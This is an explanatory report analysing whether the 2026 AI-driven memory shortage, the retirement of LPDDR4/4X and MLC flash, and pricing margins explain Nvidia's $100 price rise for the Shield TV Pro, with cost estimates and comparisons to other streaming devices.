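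Servers use around half of DRAM output, and AI accounts for most of the recent growth in server memory. None of the estimates separates out AI's use. Prices depend less on AI's total share than on how fast its demand grew compared with supply. TrendForce expects large cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026, and no memory maker can double its output in a year.

### Other causes of the shortage

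The memory industry has a long history of booms and slumps. In 2022 and 2023, a glut pushed prices so low that memory makers lost money and cut production and investment. SK Hynix, for example, said in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Factories take years to build, so those cuts left the industry with less capacity in 2025 and 2026 than it would otherwise have had. Weak prices in early 2025 gave manufacturers little reason to add more.

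Memory makers stayed cautious even after prices soared. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) notes that they preferred upgrades to expansion, and in December 2026 the firm still found them reluctant to expand NAND production. They have a business reason to be cautious, because a factory ordered in a boom may open in the next slump, and scarcity is very profitable in the meantime. Nanya, a Taiwanese maker of older types of DRAM, raised its operating margin from 6% to 39.1% in the last quarter of 2025.

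Micron attributes the shortage to AI demand and structural limits on new manufacturing capacity, according to *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026). Micron benefits from high prices and so has an interest in presenting them as unavoidable, but cleanrooms do take a long time to build. The available figures don't show whether supply is low because memory makers are unwilling to expand or because they are unable to.

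Stockpiling added to demand. According to TrendForce, PC makers bought SSDs aggressively in the first half of 2026, and some server companies stockpiled them while waiting for scarce processors. In October, PC makers were still buying extra DRAM because they expected tight supplies in 2027. Stockpiling raises prices at first but can lower them later, when companies use up their stocks. By the third quarter of 2026, large stocks had already made PC makers less willing to accept higher SSD prices.

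These other causes made the shortage worse, but AI was probably the main one. Consumer demand cannot explain the change in prices, because it was weak both when they fell in early 2025 and when they soared a year later, while orders from data centers did change. Evertiq reports that even in the third quarter of 2026, DRAM contract prices rose mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more RDIMMs on top of their long-term agreements.

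According to Choi's figures, memory makers shipped 14% more NAND in a year, while the price per bit more than quadrupled. The increase in shipments also suggests that the makers did not cause the shortage by cutting total production. Stockpiling was largely a reaction to a shortage that had already begun. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) also attributes the rise in DRAM prices to AI data centers.

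The memory makers' decisions mattered more for how the shortage was shared out. They favored servers and cut production of consumer DRAM because server memory was more profitable. AI demand was their reason, but a different allocation would have left more memory for products like the Shield, at a lower price.

### Nvidia's part in the demand

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips and sells them separately and in complete systems such as the NVL72. Its most powerful AI chips come with HBM, which Nvidia buys from the memory makers. Its server processors use LPDDR5X, so Nvidia also competes with phone makers for low-power DRAM. TrendForce lists a report titled *AI Servers Absorbing LPDRAM Capacity* beside its *3Q26 Memory Price Forecast* (2026). Nvidia's systems also increase demand for flash. In July, TrendForce cited the rollout of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform as one reason makers were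 moving capacity to data center SSDs.

Some of the pressure on memory prices comes from servers that contain no Nvidia chips. TrendForce describes general-purpose servers with x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD, as the main memory platform for AI agents. These servers use the RDIMM memory modules that pushed up contract prices in the third quarter. Nvidia contributes indirectly to this demand because its AI chips run many of the models that the agents call on, but cloud companies would need the servers whichever company's AI chips they used.

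Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card, created less demand for graphics memory than the industry had expected. Prices rose anyway because memory makers had moved capacity to other products.

TrendForce says higher memory costs give suppliers such as Nvidia more justification for charging more for servers and AI chips. Nvidia's customers may then have to spend more to get the number of chips they planned, or choose systems with less memory.

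Nvidia also seems to pay much less for memory than its large cloud customers do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that memory makers give Nvidia "Very Very Preferred" DRAM prices, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. If Nvidia got similar terms on the Shield's memory, its costs would have risen less than market prices suggest. But Nvidia discontinued the Jetson modules early, which suggests that any such discount did not extend to LPDDR4.

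## Why older kinds of memory became expensive too

Most of the memory in TrendForce's averages goes into current servers, PCs and phones. The Shield TV Pro uses types of memory from the 2010s, which have their own prices and fewer production lines. Some of those prices were climbing before the AI-driven surge of late 2025 because the largest memory makers had already decided to stop making those types.

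### The memory in the Shield

NVIDIA's *SHIELD TV Pro Product Specs* lists 3 GB of RAM but doesn't name the type. The most direct evidence from outside the company is in *arm64*, where Kling (2025) proposed code to support the 2019 Pro in Linux, the software core of Android, and described the box as having 3 GB of LPDDR4. The code also sets up non-removable storage on an eight-bit-wide connection, which fits eMMC, a simple, older package that combines NAND flash with its controller. CNX Software's *NVIDIA Launches Upgraded Shield TV with Tegra X1+ Processor* also lists 16 GB of eMMC flash for the Pro.

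The DRAM could instead be the lower-voltage LPDDR4X. The review site AndroidPCtv describes LPDDR4X support as a new feature of the Tegra X1+, and its review of the base Shield TV lists LPDDR4X and eMMC. The Nintendo Switch Lite uses a closely related Nvidia chip, and iFixit found Samsung LPDDR4X and eMMC beside it in its *Nintendo Switch Lite Teardown*. Kling may have used "LPDDR4" for either type.

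It is fairly safe to assume that the 2019 Pro uses LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X memory and eMMC storage, though a photograph of the chips on its circuit board would be better evidence than any of this. Which kind of DRAM it uses matters little here, since Samsung is retiring both together.

The type of flash inside the eMMC package is harder to guess. Older flash often stores two bits in each memory cell (MLC), while most newer flash stores three (TLC) or four. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Nintendo Switch OLED HEG-001 Handheld Game Console* found MLC in that console, which also has a Tegra X1, but Nvidia may have chosen a different type for the Shield.

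### Why an old part can rise faster than a new one

When a company closes a production line for older memory, the supply falls, and higher prices may not restore it if the company can earn more by using the factory space for something else. The price then has to rise until enough buyers decide not to buy.

A phone maker whose processor accepts both LPDDR4X and the newer LPDDR5X can easily switch to LPDDR5X once it has tested the new memory. Other buyers, including Nvidia with the Shield, use processors that accept only the older memory. Switchbrew's *Tegra X1* says the original chip accepts up to 4 GB of LPDDR3 or LPDDR4. The Tegra X1+ also accepts LPDDR4X.

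Buyers with no alternative will also tolerate a large percentage increase if memory is a small part of their product's price. A company whose $2,000 industrial camera contains $10 of memory will pay $40 rather than stop making it. The maker of a $100 phone can't absorb that increase. The Shield is in between, with an old processor, a modest price and very little memory.

Low-capacity flash chips also become scarce because flash makers cut costs by fitting more data on each die, the piece of silicon inside a chip. Each new process therefore tends to replace low-capacity dies with higher-capacity ones. A common modern die of 512 gigabits holds 64 GB, four times the Shield's storage. TrendForce's *Tight Supply of Low-Capacity NAND Flash and AI Upgrades to Drive 4.8%* (March 2026) described low-density dies as increasingly difficult to find. Some phones were getting more storage simply because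 low-capacity chips were disappearing.

Nvidia has more flexibility with eMMC storage than with DRAM. eMMC chips of different capacities use the same standard connection, so if a larger chip cost less than a scarce 16 GB one, Nvidia could probably use it with modest changes.

### What a redesign would involve

Replacing the DRAM is much harder. Chippong, a blog about buying electronic components, says that moving a product off LPDDR4 requires a revised circuit board, new tests of the electrical signals and changes to the power management chip. It also says that recertification usually delays shipments of cars, medical devices and industrial machines by 6 to 18 months. The blog is a weak source for the exact delay, but the engineering steps are standard.

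Even a change from one LPDDR4 chip to another can cause trouble. Micron's *End of Life for LPDDR4 Z41M 8Gb SDP 200b x32 Non-Automotive Packages* (2025), which retires one of the company's 8-gigabit chips, warns that the recommended replacements may not be "drop-in compatible". Customers had to order the old chip by March 30, 2026, and Micron set the last shipments for September 30. Nothing shows that Nvidia used this chip.

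The Shield would also need a different processor to use LPDDR5. Nvidia would have to adapt the Shield's software and probably renew the approvals that Netflix and Google give to streaming devices. Nvidia has not published an estimate of the cost. If the work cost $5 million and the new box sold 100,000 units a year for two years, the redesign would add $25 to the cost of each box.

Redesigning the Shield to use LPDDR5X would not get Nvidia cheap memory, because LPDDR5X has also become very expensive. If Nvidia had to do that much work, it would have good reason to build a successor with newer Wi-Fi and AV1 video instead of putting different memory in a 2019 box.

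### Retirements and price rises in 2025

The large makers were already phasing out older memory by the spring of 2025. Samsung had reportedly told customers that it would stop making one type of 8-gigabit LPDDR4, with last orders in June and last shipments by October, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to End DDR4 Production in April as Chinese Competition Grows* (2025). In June, Micron confirmed that it had sent similar notices for DDR4 and LPDDR4 to PC and data center customers, according to TrendForce's *Micron Confirms DDR4 Phase-Out with EOL Notices* (2025). Micron would keep supplying its long-term automotive, industrial and networking customers, but streaming boxes do not obviously fall into any of those groups.

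In *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices* (July 2025), TrendForce expected Korean and US makers to sharply cut or end LPDDR4X production during 2025 and 2026. LPDDR4X still made up about 42% of mobile DRAM output in 2025, measured in bits, and many cheap phone processors supported nothing newer. Phone makers rushed to buy it before it ran out, which TrendForce considered the main cause of the recent price increases.

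TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q25* (2025) reports further significant price increases in the third quarter for LPDDR4X, the older memory, and comparatively moderate ones for the newer LPDDR5X. TrendForce thought LPDDR4X might soon become the more expensive of the two.

Flash followed a similar pattern. TrendForce's *eMMC/UFS Contract Price 3Q25* (2025) forecast flat prices overall for eMMC and for UFS, the faster storage in newer phones, but MLC-based eMMC kept rising in price. Samsung, once the largest MLC supplier, had announced in March 2025 that it would leave the business, with final shipments in June 2026. TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026) predicted that global capacity to make MLC would shrink by 41.7% in 2026.

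### The surge of 2026

The table gives TrendForce's estimates and forecasts of quarter-to-quarter changes in contract prices. Consumer DRAM includes the older DDR2, DDR3 and DDR4 chips in televisions, set-top boxes and network equipment. It is a different product from LPDDR4 but has been losing many of the same suppliers.

| Quarter | LPDDR4X | Consumer DRAM | eMMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | significant rise, no figure | no figure | flat, but MLC types rising |
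| Q4 2025 | no figure | no figure | +5–10% |
| Q1 2026 | no figure | +75–80% | sharp rise, no figure |
| Q2 2026 | at least +70–75% | +45–50% | MLC and older TLC types doubled |
| Q3 2026 | +8–13% (all mobile DRAM) | further rise, no figure | much smaller rise, no figure |

In March 2026, prices rose fastest for the smallest consumer DRAM chips. Evertiq's *Limited capacity and order shifts push consumer DRAM prices higher* (2026) reports that the average price of 4-gigabit DDR4 chips rose more than 20% that month, much more than the price of larger chips. Taiwanese makers had moved production to DDR4 to serve customers the large makers were dropping. That left less capacity for the even older DDR3 and DDR2, whose prices rose 20–40% in the same month.

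However, consumer DRAM prices as a whole did not rise faster than those of newer memory. Based partly on the second-quarter forecast, they rose to 2.5 to 2.7 times their starting level in the first half of 2026, while conventional DRAM prices overall rose to 3.0 to 3.2 times theirs. The March figures show that prices of small, old chips can jump suddenly, but not that old DRAM rose more than new DRAM over a longer period.

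Samsung stopped taking orders for LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X in the spring. According to SemiMedia's *Samsung to phase out LPDDR4/4X, shifts focus to LPDDR5 and advanced DRAM* (2026), Samsung planned to continue production through the end of the year, but only to fill confirmed orders. By early May, its website listed both products as discontinued (SamMobile, 2026). A customer that relied on Samsung therefore had to decide by about April how much of this memory it would ever need, or find another supplier.

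In May, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that LPDDR4X prices would rise by at least 70–75% in the second quarter. That is the best available figure for the Shield's DRAM, and it exceeds the 58–63% forecast for conventional DRAM as a whole. LPDDR5X prices rose slightly more, by 78–83%, so the older type was no longer rising faster, as it had been the previous summer.

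Prices for the older kinds of flash rose even faster. TrendForce's *eMMC/UFS Contract Price 2Q26* (2026) reports that MLC and older TLC versions of eMMC doubled in price in the second quarter, while UFS rose by about 89% on average. Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *MLC NAND Spot Prices Reportedly Triple Since Late 2025* (2026) put the spot price of 64-gigabit (8 GB) MLC chips at $20 to $28 in May, at least triple the price at the end of 2025.

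The increases became much smaller in the third quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 8–13% for all types of mobile DRAM. Phone makers had accepted almost any price in the first half of the year, but by August they held 12 to 14 weeks of stock and were in less of a hurry to accept new ones. If LPDDR4X rose in line with other mobile DRAM, it cost at least 1.8 to 2.0 times as much in the third quarter as in the first, not counting any earlier increases.

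### AI demand and planned retirements

Memory makers would have retired these parts even without the shortage. By April 2025, Samsung had been preparing for months to end LPDDR4 production, because Chinese rivals were winning orders for cheap phones and squeezing its profits. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, blamed aggressive Chinese pricing for a fall of more than 60% in average memory prices between 2023 and 2024. MLC flash had also become unprofitable. The price rises of mid-2025 therefore came mostly from planned retirements, though AI had some influence even then, since Samsung wanted to concentrate on HBM and LPDDR5.

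AI explains much more of the increase in 2026. LPDDR5X was a current product with growing use in AI servers, and its price rose as fast as that of LPDDR4X in the second quarter. Something that affected both types must have caused most of the rise, because the retirement of LPDDR4X affected LPDDR5X only indirectly, through buyers who switched. Similarly, the price of UFS flash rose by 89% while prices of the older eMMC types doubled, so the retirement of small, old flash may have added only about a tenth to the increase in that quarter.

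In July 2025, TrendForce expected the LPDDR4X shortage to ease after early 2026, once LPDDR5X was plentiful enough for more phone makers to switch. But data centers then took so much memory that LPDDR5X became scarce too, and switching no longer saved money.

High prices can also lead a manufacturer to postpone retiring an older kind of memory. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, decided to keep making DDR4 into 2026, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. Samsung still went ahead with ending LPDDR4X, and Android Authority's *How Samsung's latest RAM decision will hurt budget Android phones* (2026) attributes this to the higher profits on newer memory. In March 2026, Samsung also began closing its last line for older flash, which could process 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, and converting the site to finish its newest DRAM. These retirements were already planned, but AI demand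 made them more costly to reverse.

### Chinese suppliers and easier supply

Other suppliers remained in the market after Samsung's exit. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker, had become the largest supplier of LPDDR4X by November 2025, according to TrendForce's *CXMT* (2025). In April 2026, Gizchina's *Samsung Is Killing LPDDR4* (2026) reported that the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice had agreed to buy $825 million of DRAM from CXMT, almost five times as much as in its deal the year before. The two companies planned to supply LPDDR4X, DDR4 and DDR3 to customers that still needed them, according to a Korean report cited in Ganti's *Samsung to shutter LPDDR4 memory production by the end of 2026* (2026).

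This weakens the idea that Nvidia could not get the memory at all, but it may not have made the memory cheap. Han reported in *CXMT fills LPDDR4X gap as non-China CSPs seek capacity* that cloud companies outside China were also seeking capacity at CXMT, and in August TrendForce expected CXMT to raise its prices faster than Samsung to catch up. Nvidia has not disclosed who supplies the Shield's memory, and an American company may hesitate to depend on a Chinese supplier while the two governments restrict trade in chips.

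The scarcity argument is weaker for storage. In July, TrendForce said eMMC and UFS were relatively more abundant after a long period of tight supply, because phone makers were buying less. TrendForce's *eMMC/UFS Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers had won the vast majority of orders by asking for smaller price increases, and forecasts that prices will level off. Nvidia raised the price of the Pro two or three months later, when eMMC was easier to buy than it had been in the spring.

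Prices for eMMC were still at or near a record even though supply had eased. If Nvidia bought chips in May or June, after the steepest increases, the boxes could easily have gone on sale in September or October, after being assembled and shipped to American shops. The price rise fits the memory prices of the second quarter better than the calmer market of the third.

Such a delay doesn't explain Nvidia's purchases later in the summer. By then it could have asked several eMMC suppliers for offers and bargained over the price, as phone makers were doing. If it still paid the highest prices, it was either bound by an earlier agreement or, as Olšan suspects, not trying very hard to keep the Shield's costs down.

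## How much of the $100 memory could account for

Olšan doubts that a box with so little memory could have become $100 more expensive to make. Nvidia does not publish what it pays for the Shield's memory, so a rough calculation to test this has to use market prices and figures from other companies that buy similar chips.

### The formula and the break-even test

For the Pro's 3 GB of DRAM and 16 GB of flash:

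*added memory cost = 3 × rise in the DRAM price per GB + 16 × rise in the flash price per GB*

*rise in the retail price = added memory cost × pass-through*

For example, if DRAM rose by $10 per gigabyte and flash by $0.50, the memory in each box would cost $38 more. At a pass-through of 1.5, the retail price would rise by $57.

The same formula gives the rise in DRAM prices that would explain the full $100 if storage cost no more than before: $33 per gigabyte at a pass-through of 1, $22 at 1.5 and $17 at 2. A gigabyte cost only about $2 to $3 in early 2025, so even a $17 rise would have seemed absurd then.

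### The price of 3 GB of DRAM

TrendForce keeps its dollar prices for LPDDR4X for subscribers. The nearest public prices are for DDR4 and LPDDR5.

On September 30, 2026, two days before the Shield's new price became widely known, TrendForce (2026) put the average contract price of an 8-gigabit (1 GB) DDR4 chip at $26, up from $16 in the spring. The September prices ranged from $23.50 to $35.50, so 3 GB could cost one buyer $70.50 and another $106.50. A buyer who bargained poorly could therefore pay up to $36 more, about a third of the $100 increase, which gives some support to Olšan's suggestion that Nvidia may not have bargained hard.

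Wccftech's *Mobile DRAM prices expected to increase* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $10 per gigabyte for LPDDR5 under contract, three times the price in early 2025, which implies a starting price of about $3.30. Wccftech expected the price to reach $19.30 to $19.80 in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce later estimated a somewhat smaller rise for that quarter and a further small rise in the third. Together, these estimates put the price at $19 to $21 by the time the Shield's price went up, about $17 more per gigabyte than in early 2025.

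The best evidence about LPDDR4 itself comes from Raspberry Pi, a British company that uses it in its small, cheap Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 computers. On April 1, 2026, the company reported that the price of this memory had risen sevenfold in a year and that it was passing on "a portion" of the increase to customers. According to BGR's *Not Even The Raspberry Pi Is Safe From The RAM Crisis* (2026), the 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5 had gone from $80 to $175 by then, and the 16 GB version from $120 to $305. Both increases work out to about $12 per gigabyte.

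These figures give a rough minimum for the price of LPDDR4. If Raspberry Pi passed on only part of the increase, the price must have risen by more than $12 per gigabyte. A sevenfold rise adds six times the starting price, so the price must have started above $2 and passed $14 by April. Applying TrendForce's estimated increases for the next two quarters to the $14 gives $26 to $28, close to the contract price of DDR4. That range would be too high if the sevenfold figure already included some of the second-quarter increase.

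However, a buyer can pay much less than the market price for a while. In April, Raspberry Pi introduced a Raspberry Pi 4 with 3 GB of LPDDR4, the same amount as in the Shield, for $83.75. At $26 per gigabyte, its memory alone would cost $78, leaving less than $6 for the processor, the circuit board, assembly and the retailer's margin.

Raspberry Pi could charge so little partly because it had bought memory early. In a statement to investors, Raspberry Pi (2026) credited its strong results for the first half of 2026 partly to low-capacity DRAM it had stockpiled during 2025, and said it expected to earn less per unit in the second half. On October 1, it raised the price of its 2 GB boards by $12.50. Upton (2026) explained in *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* that holding the old price had become "unsustainable". The 3 GB board stayed at $83.75, now $16.25 more than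 the 2 GB version of the same model.

If Nvidia also used up cheap memory over the summer, it would have faced the whole increase at once when it needed more.

Spot prices give the highest estimate. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year* reports a price of about $74.10 for a DDR4 chip that had cost around $3.20 a year earlier. The article describes the chip as 16 GB, but chips of this type hold 16 gigabits, or 2 GB, so the price was about $37 per gigabyte, up from $1.60. The price had already begun to fall from its peak. Large companies do not normally buy on the spot market, but one may have to if it needs a small quantity of a discontinued chip.

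### The price of 16 GB of flash

The storage is harder to price because the cost of flash per gigabyte varies widely with its packaging. Large solid-state drives give the lowest estimate. In July 2025, the contract price of a basic 1 TB drive for PCs averaged $71.10, or about 7 cents per gigabyte (TrendForce, 2025). In November 2026, the 1 TB drives listed by TrendForce (2026) sold for $140 to $260, or 14 to 26 cents per gigabyte. Even the largest difference between these prices would add only $3 to the cost of 16 GB.

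Small chips cost more per gigabyte because each one needs its own controller, packaging and testing. Han reports in *eMMC shortage sends NAND prices soaring, with further gains ahead* that contract prices for MLC flash doubled in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce found that many eMMC quotes doubled in the second quarter. If Nvidia paid $5 for a 16 GB eMMC chip in 2025 and its price doubled both times, the chip would now cost $20, adding $15 to the cost of each box. The $5 is an assumption, not a published price.

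The increase would be larger if the Shield uses MLC flash and Nvidia had to pay spot prices. At May's spot price of $20 to $28 for 8 GB, 16 GB would cost $40 to $56, at least $27 to $37 more than at the end of 2025.

A distributor's listing suggests that this range is reasonable for small orders. In March, element14 listed a 16 GB industrial eMMC chip with MLC flash at about 187 yuan each for orders of 50 or more, or about $27 before tax at seven yuan to the dollar. If this price also doubled in the second quarter, it would have reached about $53. Nvidia should pay less than a customer buying 50 industrial chips from a distributor.

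### From memory prices to the price of the Pro

The table combines these prices. Its last column gives the pass-through at which the added memory cost would raise the Pro's price by $100.

| Case | Basis | DRAM, rise per GB | 3 GB of DRAM | 16 GB of flash | Total added cost | Pass-through needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Raspberry Pi's retail increases to April; large SSDs | $12 | $36 | $3 | $39 | 2.6 |
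| Middle | LPDDR5 contract price; assumed eMMC price | $17 | $51 | $15 | $66 | 1.5 |
| High | DDR4 contract price; MLC spot price | $24 | $72 | $32 | $104 | 1.0 |
| Spot | DDR4 and MLC spot prices | $35 | $105 | $32 | $137 | 0.7 |

Memory could therefore account for most or even all of the $100. In the middle case, the Pro's memory and storage would have cost about $15 in early 2025 and about $80 by the autumn of 2026. The Pro has little memory by current standards, as Olšan rightly says, but that memory may have become its most expensive component. In April, Geerling (2026) found in *DRAM pricing is killing the hobbyist SBC market* that low-power DRAM already made up most of the cost of a board for the makers of small computers he had asked.

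The DRAM price matters most. An error of $5 per gigabyte changes the total by $15, the same as the increase assumed for storage in the middle case. Including that storage increase lowers the break-even rise in DRAM to $28 per gigabyte at a pass-through of 1, $17 at 1.5 and $12 at 2.

The middle case may be too low if Nvidia buys LPDDR4 at current prices, since Raspberry Pi's figures imply $26 or more per gigabyte. It may be too high if Nvidia had old stock or a good contract. For example, if Nvidia paid about the spring price of DDR4, its DRAM would have cost about $43 more per box than in early 2025. Adding $15 for storage would bring the increase to $58, and memory would then account for the full $100 only with a pass-through of 1.7.

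Nvidia may have been justified in raising the price even if it was selling old stock. If it sells a box built with $15 of memory and the memory for the next one costs $80, it needs enough money from the sale to build the replacement and continue production. Many companies set prices this way.

### Why the price can rise by more than the cost

Raspberry Pi aims for a pass-through of about 1, meaning it raises prices by about a dollar for each dollar its costs rise. According to MarketBeat's *Raspberry Pi H2 Earnings Call Highlights*, an automated summary of its investor call, Raspberry Pi wants to maintain its gross profit per unit, which was $8.70 in 2025.

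A company that wants to keep the same percentage margin has to raise its price by more than the added cost. If the margin is *m*, the price is the cost divided by 1 − *m*, so each extra dollar of cost raises the price by 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) dollars. Raspberry Pi reported a gross margin of 24.1% for 2025 (Raspberry Pi, 2026). A company that kept that margin would raise its price by about $1.30 for each extra dollar of cost, a pass-through of about 1.3.

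Shops often take a percentage too. If a shop keeps 15% of the retail price, each extra dollar it pays the manufacturer raises the retail price by $1 ÷ 0.85, or about $1.18. The two effects multiply, so a manufacturer with a 24.1% margin that sells through such a shop has a total pass-through of about 1.55, and the $66 in the middle case becomes $102.

Ordinary margins and plausible memory prices can thus produce almost exactly Nvidia's $100 increase. The close match is partly luck, because neither Nvidia's margin on the Shield nor the shops' share is public. At a pass-through of 1, the same $66 would have raised the Pro's price to about $266, and Nvidia would have added the other $34 for other costs or profit. In the low case, memory would leave $61 of the increase unexplained, and margins of this size would cover only about $21 of that.

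Nvidia also made one large increase, while Raspberry Pi made several smaller ones. Raspberry Pi's *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) announced increases only two months after an earlier round, and the company raised prices again in April, October and November. A company that rarely changes its price has reason to allow for future cost increases and to round up to a familiar price. If its costs justified a price of $280, it might well charge $299.99.

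### Inflation, tariffs and other costs

Inflation had made the old price unusually low in real terms. US consumer prices rose by about 26% between October 2019 and September 2025. If they rose another 3% over the following year, the total increase would be about 30%, and the launch price of $199.99 would equal about $260 in 2026 dollars. After inflation, the new price would therefore be about 15% higher than the launch price, not 50%.

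Adjusting for inflation makes $299.99 look less extreme but does not explain the timing, because inflation built up over seven years in which Nvidia hardly changed the price. Consumer prices also include rent, food and medical care, which have little to do with the cost of a circuit board. Inflation probably did raise some of Nvidia's costs, such as shipping and the wages of the engineers who update the software. Nvidia may have absorbed these increases for years, then recovered them when memory costs forced it to change the price anyway.

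US tariffs could also have made the box more expensive to import. The amount depends on where Nvidia has the Shield built, how customs officials classify it and what value Nvidia declares. A 10% duty on a box declared at $120 would add $12. If higher memory prices raised the declared value by $66, the duty would rise by $6.60.

Two facts count against tariffs as a main cause. Nvidia kept the US price at $199.99 throughout the tariff increases of 2025, and the lowest price in Germany, where US tariffs do not apply, also rose by 50%. A company can spread the cost of a tariff over customers in other countries, but it would be odd for Nvidia to do this more than a year late.

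Small production runs raise costs in other ways. A factory has to set up its machines whether it builds 5,000 boxes or 500,000, and suppliers charge small customers more. At element14, for example, the price of a 16 GB chip was 27% lower for an order of 50 than for a single chip. Higher prices can raise the cost per box further by reducing sales. If software and support for the Shield cost Nvidia $2 million a year, that would be $20 per box at annual sales of 100,000, and almost $27 if sales fell to 75,000.

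Other parts may also have become more expensive, since Nvidia did not blame memory alone in its statement. When Raspberry Pi raised the price of its 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5 by another $80 in November, *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products* (Upton, 2026) mentioned "other ongoing component shortages" besides the lack of alternative memory suppliers, but did not name the components. The Shield's most expensive part besides memory is probably its processor, which Nvidia designs itself and has made with an old process. Increases of a few dollars each for power chips, the circuit board and wireless parts could still add $10 to the cost of a box, or about $15 to its price at a pass-through of 1.5.

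### Applying the formula to the base Shield TV

In the middle case, the memory in the base Shield TV would have cost about $42 more: $34 for its 2 GB of DRAM and $7.50 for its 8 GB of flash. That is 63% of the added memory cost for the Pro.

An increase proportional to the Pro's $100 would have raised the base model's price to about $213, more than the better Pro model had cost before.

This helps explain why Nvidia might have expected the base model to sell badly, but not why it dropped that model and kept the Pro. At $213, the base model would have been $87 cheaper than the new Pro, compared with $50 before. It would have become the better bargain for anyone who only wanted to stream films.

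Other companies moved toward products with less memory. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* predicted that the cheapest phones would return to 4 GB of DRAM, and Raspberry Pi designed its 3 GB board so that customers would not pay for memory they did not need. Nvidia already had a model with less memory but discontinued it. Its decision must have depended on something besides the cost of memory per box, such as weak sales or cheaper rivals.

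A limited supply of memory is another possible reason. With 6 GB of DRAM, Nvidia could build two Pros, which sold for $400 in total at the old prices, or three base models, which sold for $450. But the third box needs its own processor, power supply, case and remote, and shops take a share of each sale. If these other costs were the same for both models and came to more than $50 per box, as they very likely did, Nvidia would have earned more from the two Pros. So if Nvidia had too little memory for both models, it had good reason to use what it had in the Pro.

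That argument works only if Nvidia could not get as much memory as it wanted. If it could have bought any amount, even at a high price, it could have kept selling both models as long as each made a profit.

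## How other devices' prices changed

Many other devices that use memory also became more expensive in 2026. Olšan compares the Shield TV Pro with Nintendo's Switch 2 console, whose price rose by only $50 even though it has four times as much DRAM and sixteen times as much storage. Other streaming boxes are more similar to the Shield, and several of them also became about 50% more expensive.

The table gives US prices. The main sources are MacRumors' *Apple TV and HomePod Just Went Up in Price* (2026), The Desk's *Roku raises prices of streaming devices, ongoing memory shortage blamed* (2026), Herrera's *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (2026), TechRepublic's *Google TV Streamer Jumps to $150 as Component Costs Rise* (2026), and HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 Price Hike Confirmed*.

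| Device | Old price | New price | Rise | Date | DRAM | Storage | Maker's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | $55 | $100 | 82% | Dec 2025 to Apr 2026 | 4 GB | none built in | cost of LPDDR4 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | $3,999 | $4,699 | 18% | Feb 2026 | 128 GB | 4 TB | limited memory supply |
| Apple TV, Wi-Fi | $129 | $199 | 54% | June 2026 | no figure | 64 GB | memory and storage costs |
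| Apple TV, Ethernet | $149 | $249 | 67% | June 2026 | no figure | 128 GB | memory and storage costs |
| Walmart Onn 4K Pro | $44.73 | $59.88 | 34% | by July 2026, new version | 3 GB | 32 GB | none reported |
| Roku Ultra | $100 | $150 | 50% | July 2026 | no figure | no figure | shortage of memory and other parts |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $59.99 | $84.99 | 42% | Aug 2026 | 2 GB | 16 GB | memory and storage costs |
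| Google TV Streamer | $99.99 | $149.99 | 50% | Aug 2026 | 4 GB | 32 GB | component costs |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | Sept 2026 | 12 GB | 256 GB | "changes in market conditions" |
| Shield TV Pro | $199.99 | $299.99 | 50% | by Oct 2, 2026 | 3 GB | 16 GB | component costs, including memory |

Nvidia's percentage increase is ordinary for a streaming box. In dollars, it equals the increase for the Apple TV with Ethernet, the largest among the other boxes. It looks unusual only relative to the Shield's amount of memory. The Shield's price rose by $33 per gigabyte of DRAM, compared with $12.50 for the Google TV Streamer and the Fire TV Stick, $11.25 for the Raspberry Pi 4 and about $4 for the Switch 2. These figures are a rough comparison, not an estimate of cost, because they attribute the whole increase to DRAM.

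### Nintendo's Switch 2

Nintendo did not say that memory was the reason for its price increase. Edwards (2026) complains in *The Switch 2 Costs $500 Today* that the company's six-sentence notice explains almost nothing. HotHardware infers the link to memory from the state of the market.

Nintendo's $50 increase was almost certainly smaller than the rise in the market price of its memory. At the $17 per gigabyte assumed in the middle case for the Shield, the console's 12 GB of DRAM would have added $204 to its cost, before any increase for storage. Nintendo must have paid much less than that for its memory, accepted a lower profit, or both, so its price increase is poor evidence of what memory cost other companies.

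Nintendo can afford a lower profit on the console because it also sells games and takes a share of other publishers' sales. Nvidia sells GeForce Now subscriptions, but a Shield owner who only watches films pays Nvidia nothing after buying the box. Nintendo also orders memory for millions of consoles a year, so suppliers have more reason to sign a long agreement with it.

The type of memory matters less to a device's price than it might seem. The Switch 2 uses LPDDR5X, whose price rose slightly faster than that of LPDDR4X in the second quarter. But Nintendo can buy LPDDR5X from all the large manufacturers, while Samsung is abandoning LPDDR4X.

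Nintendo also set its price earlier than Nvidia did. It announced the US increase together with a Japanese one that took effect in late May, so it had chosen $499.99 before memory prices finished rising in the second quarter. Nvidia's new price appeared at least four months later.

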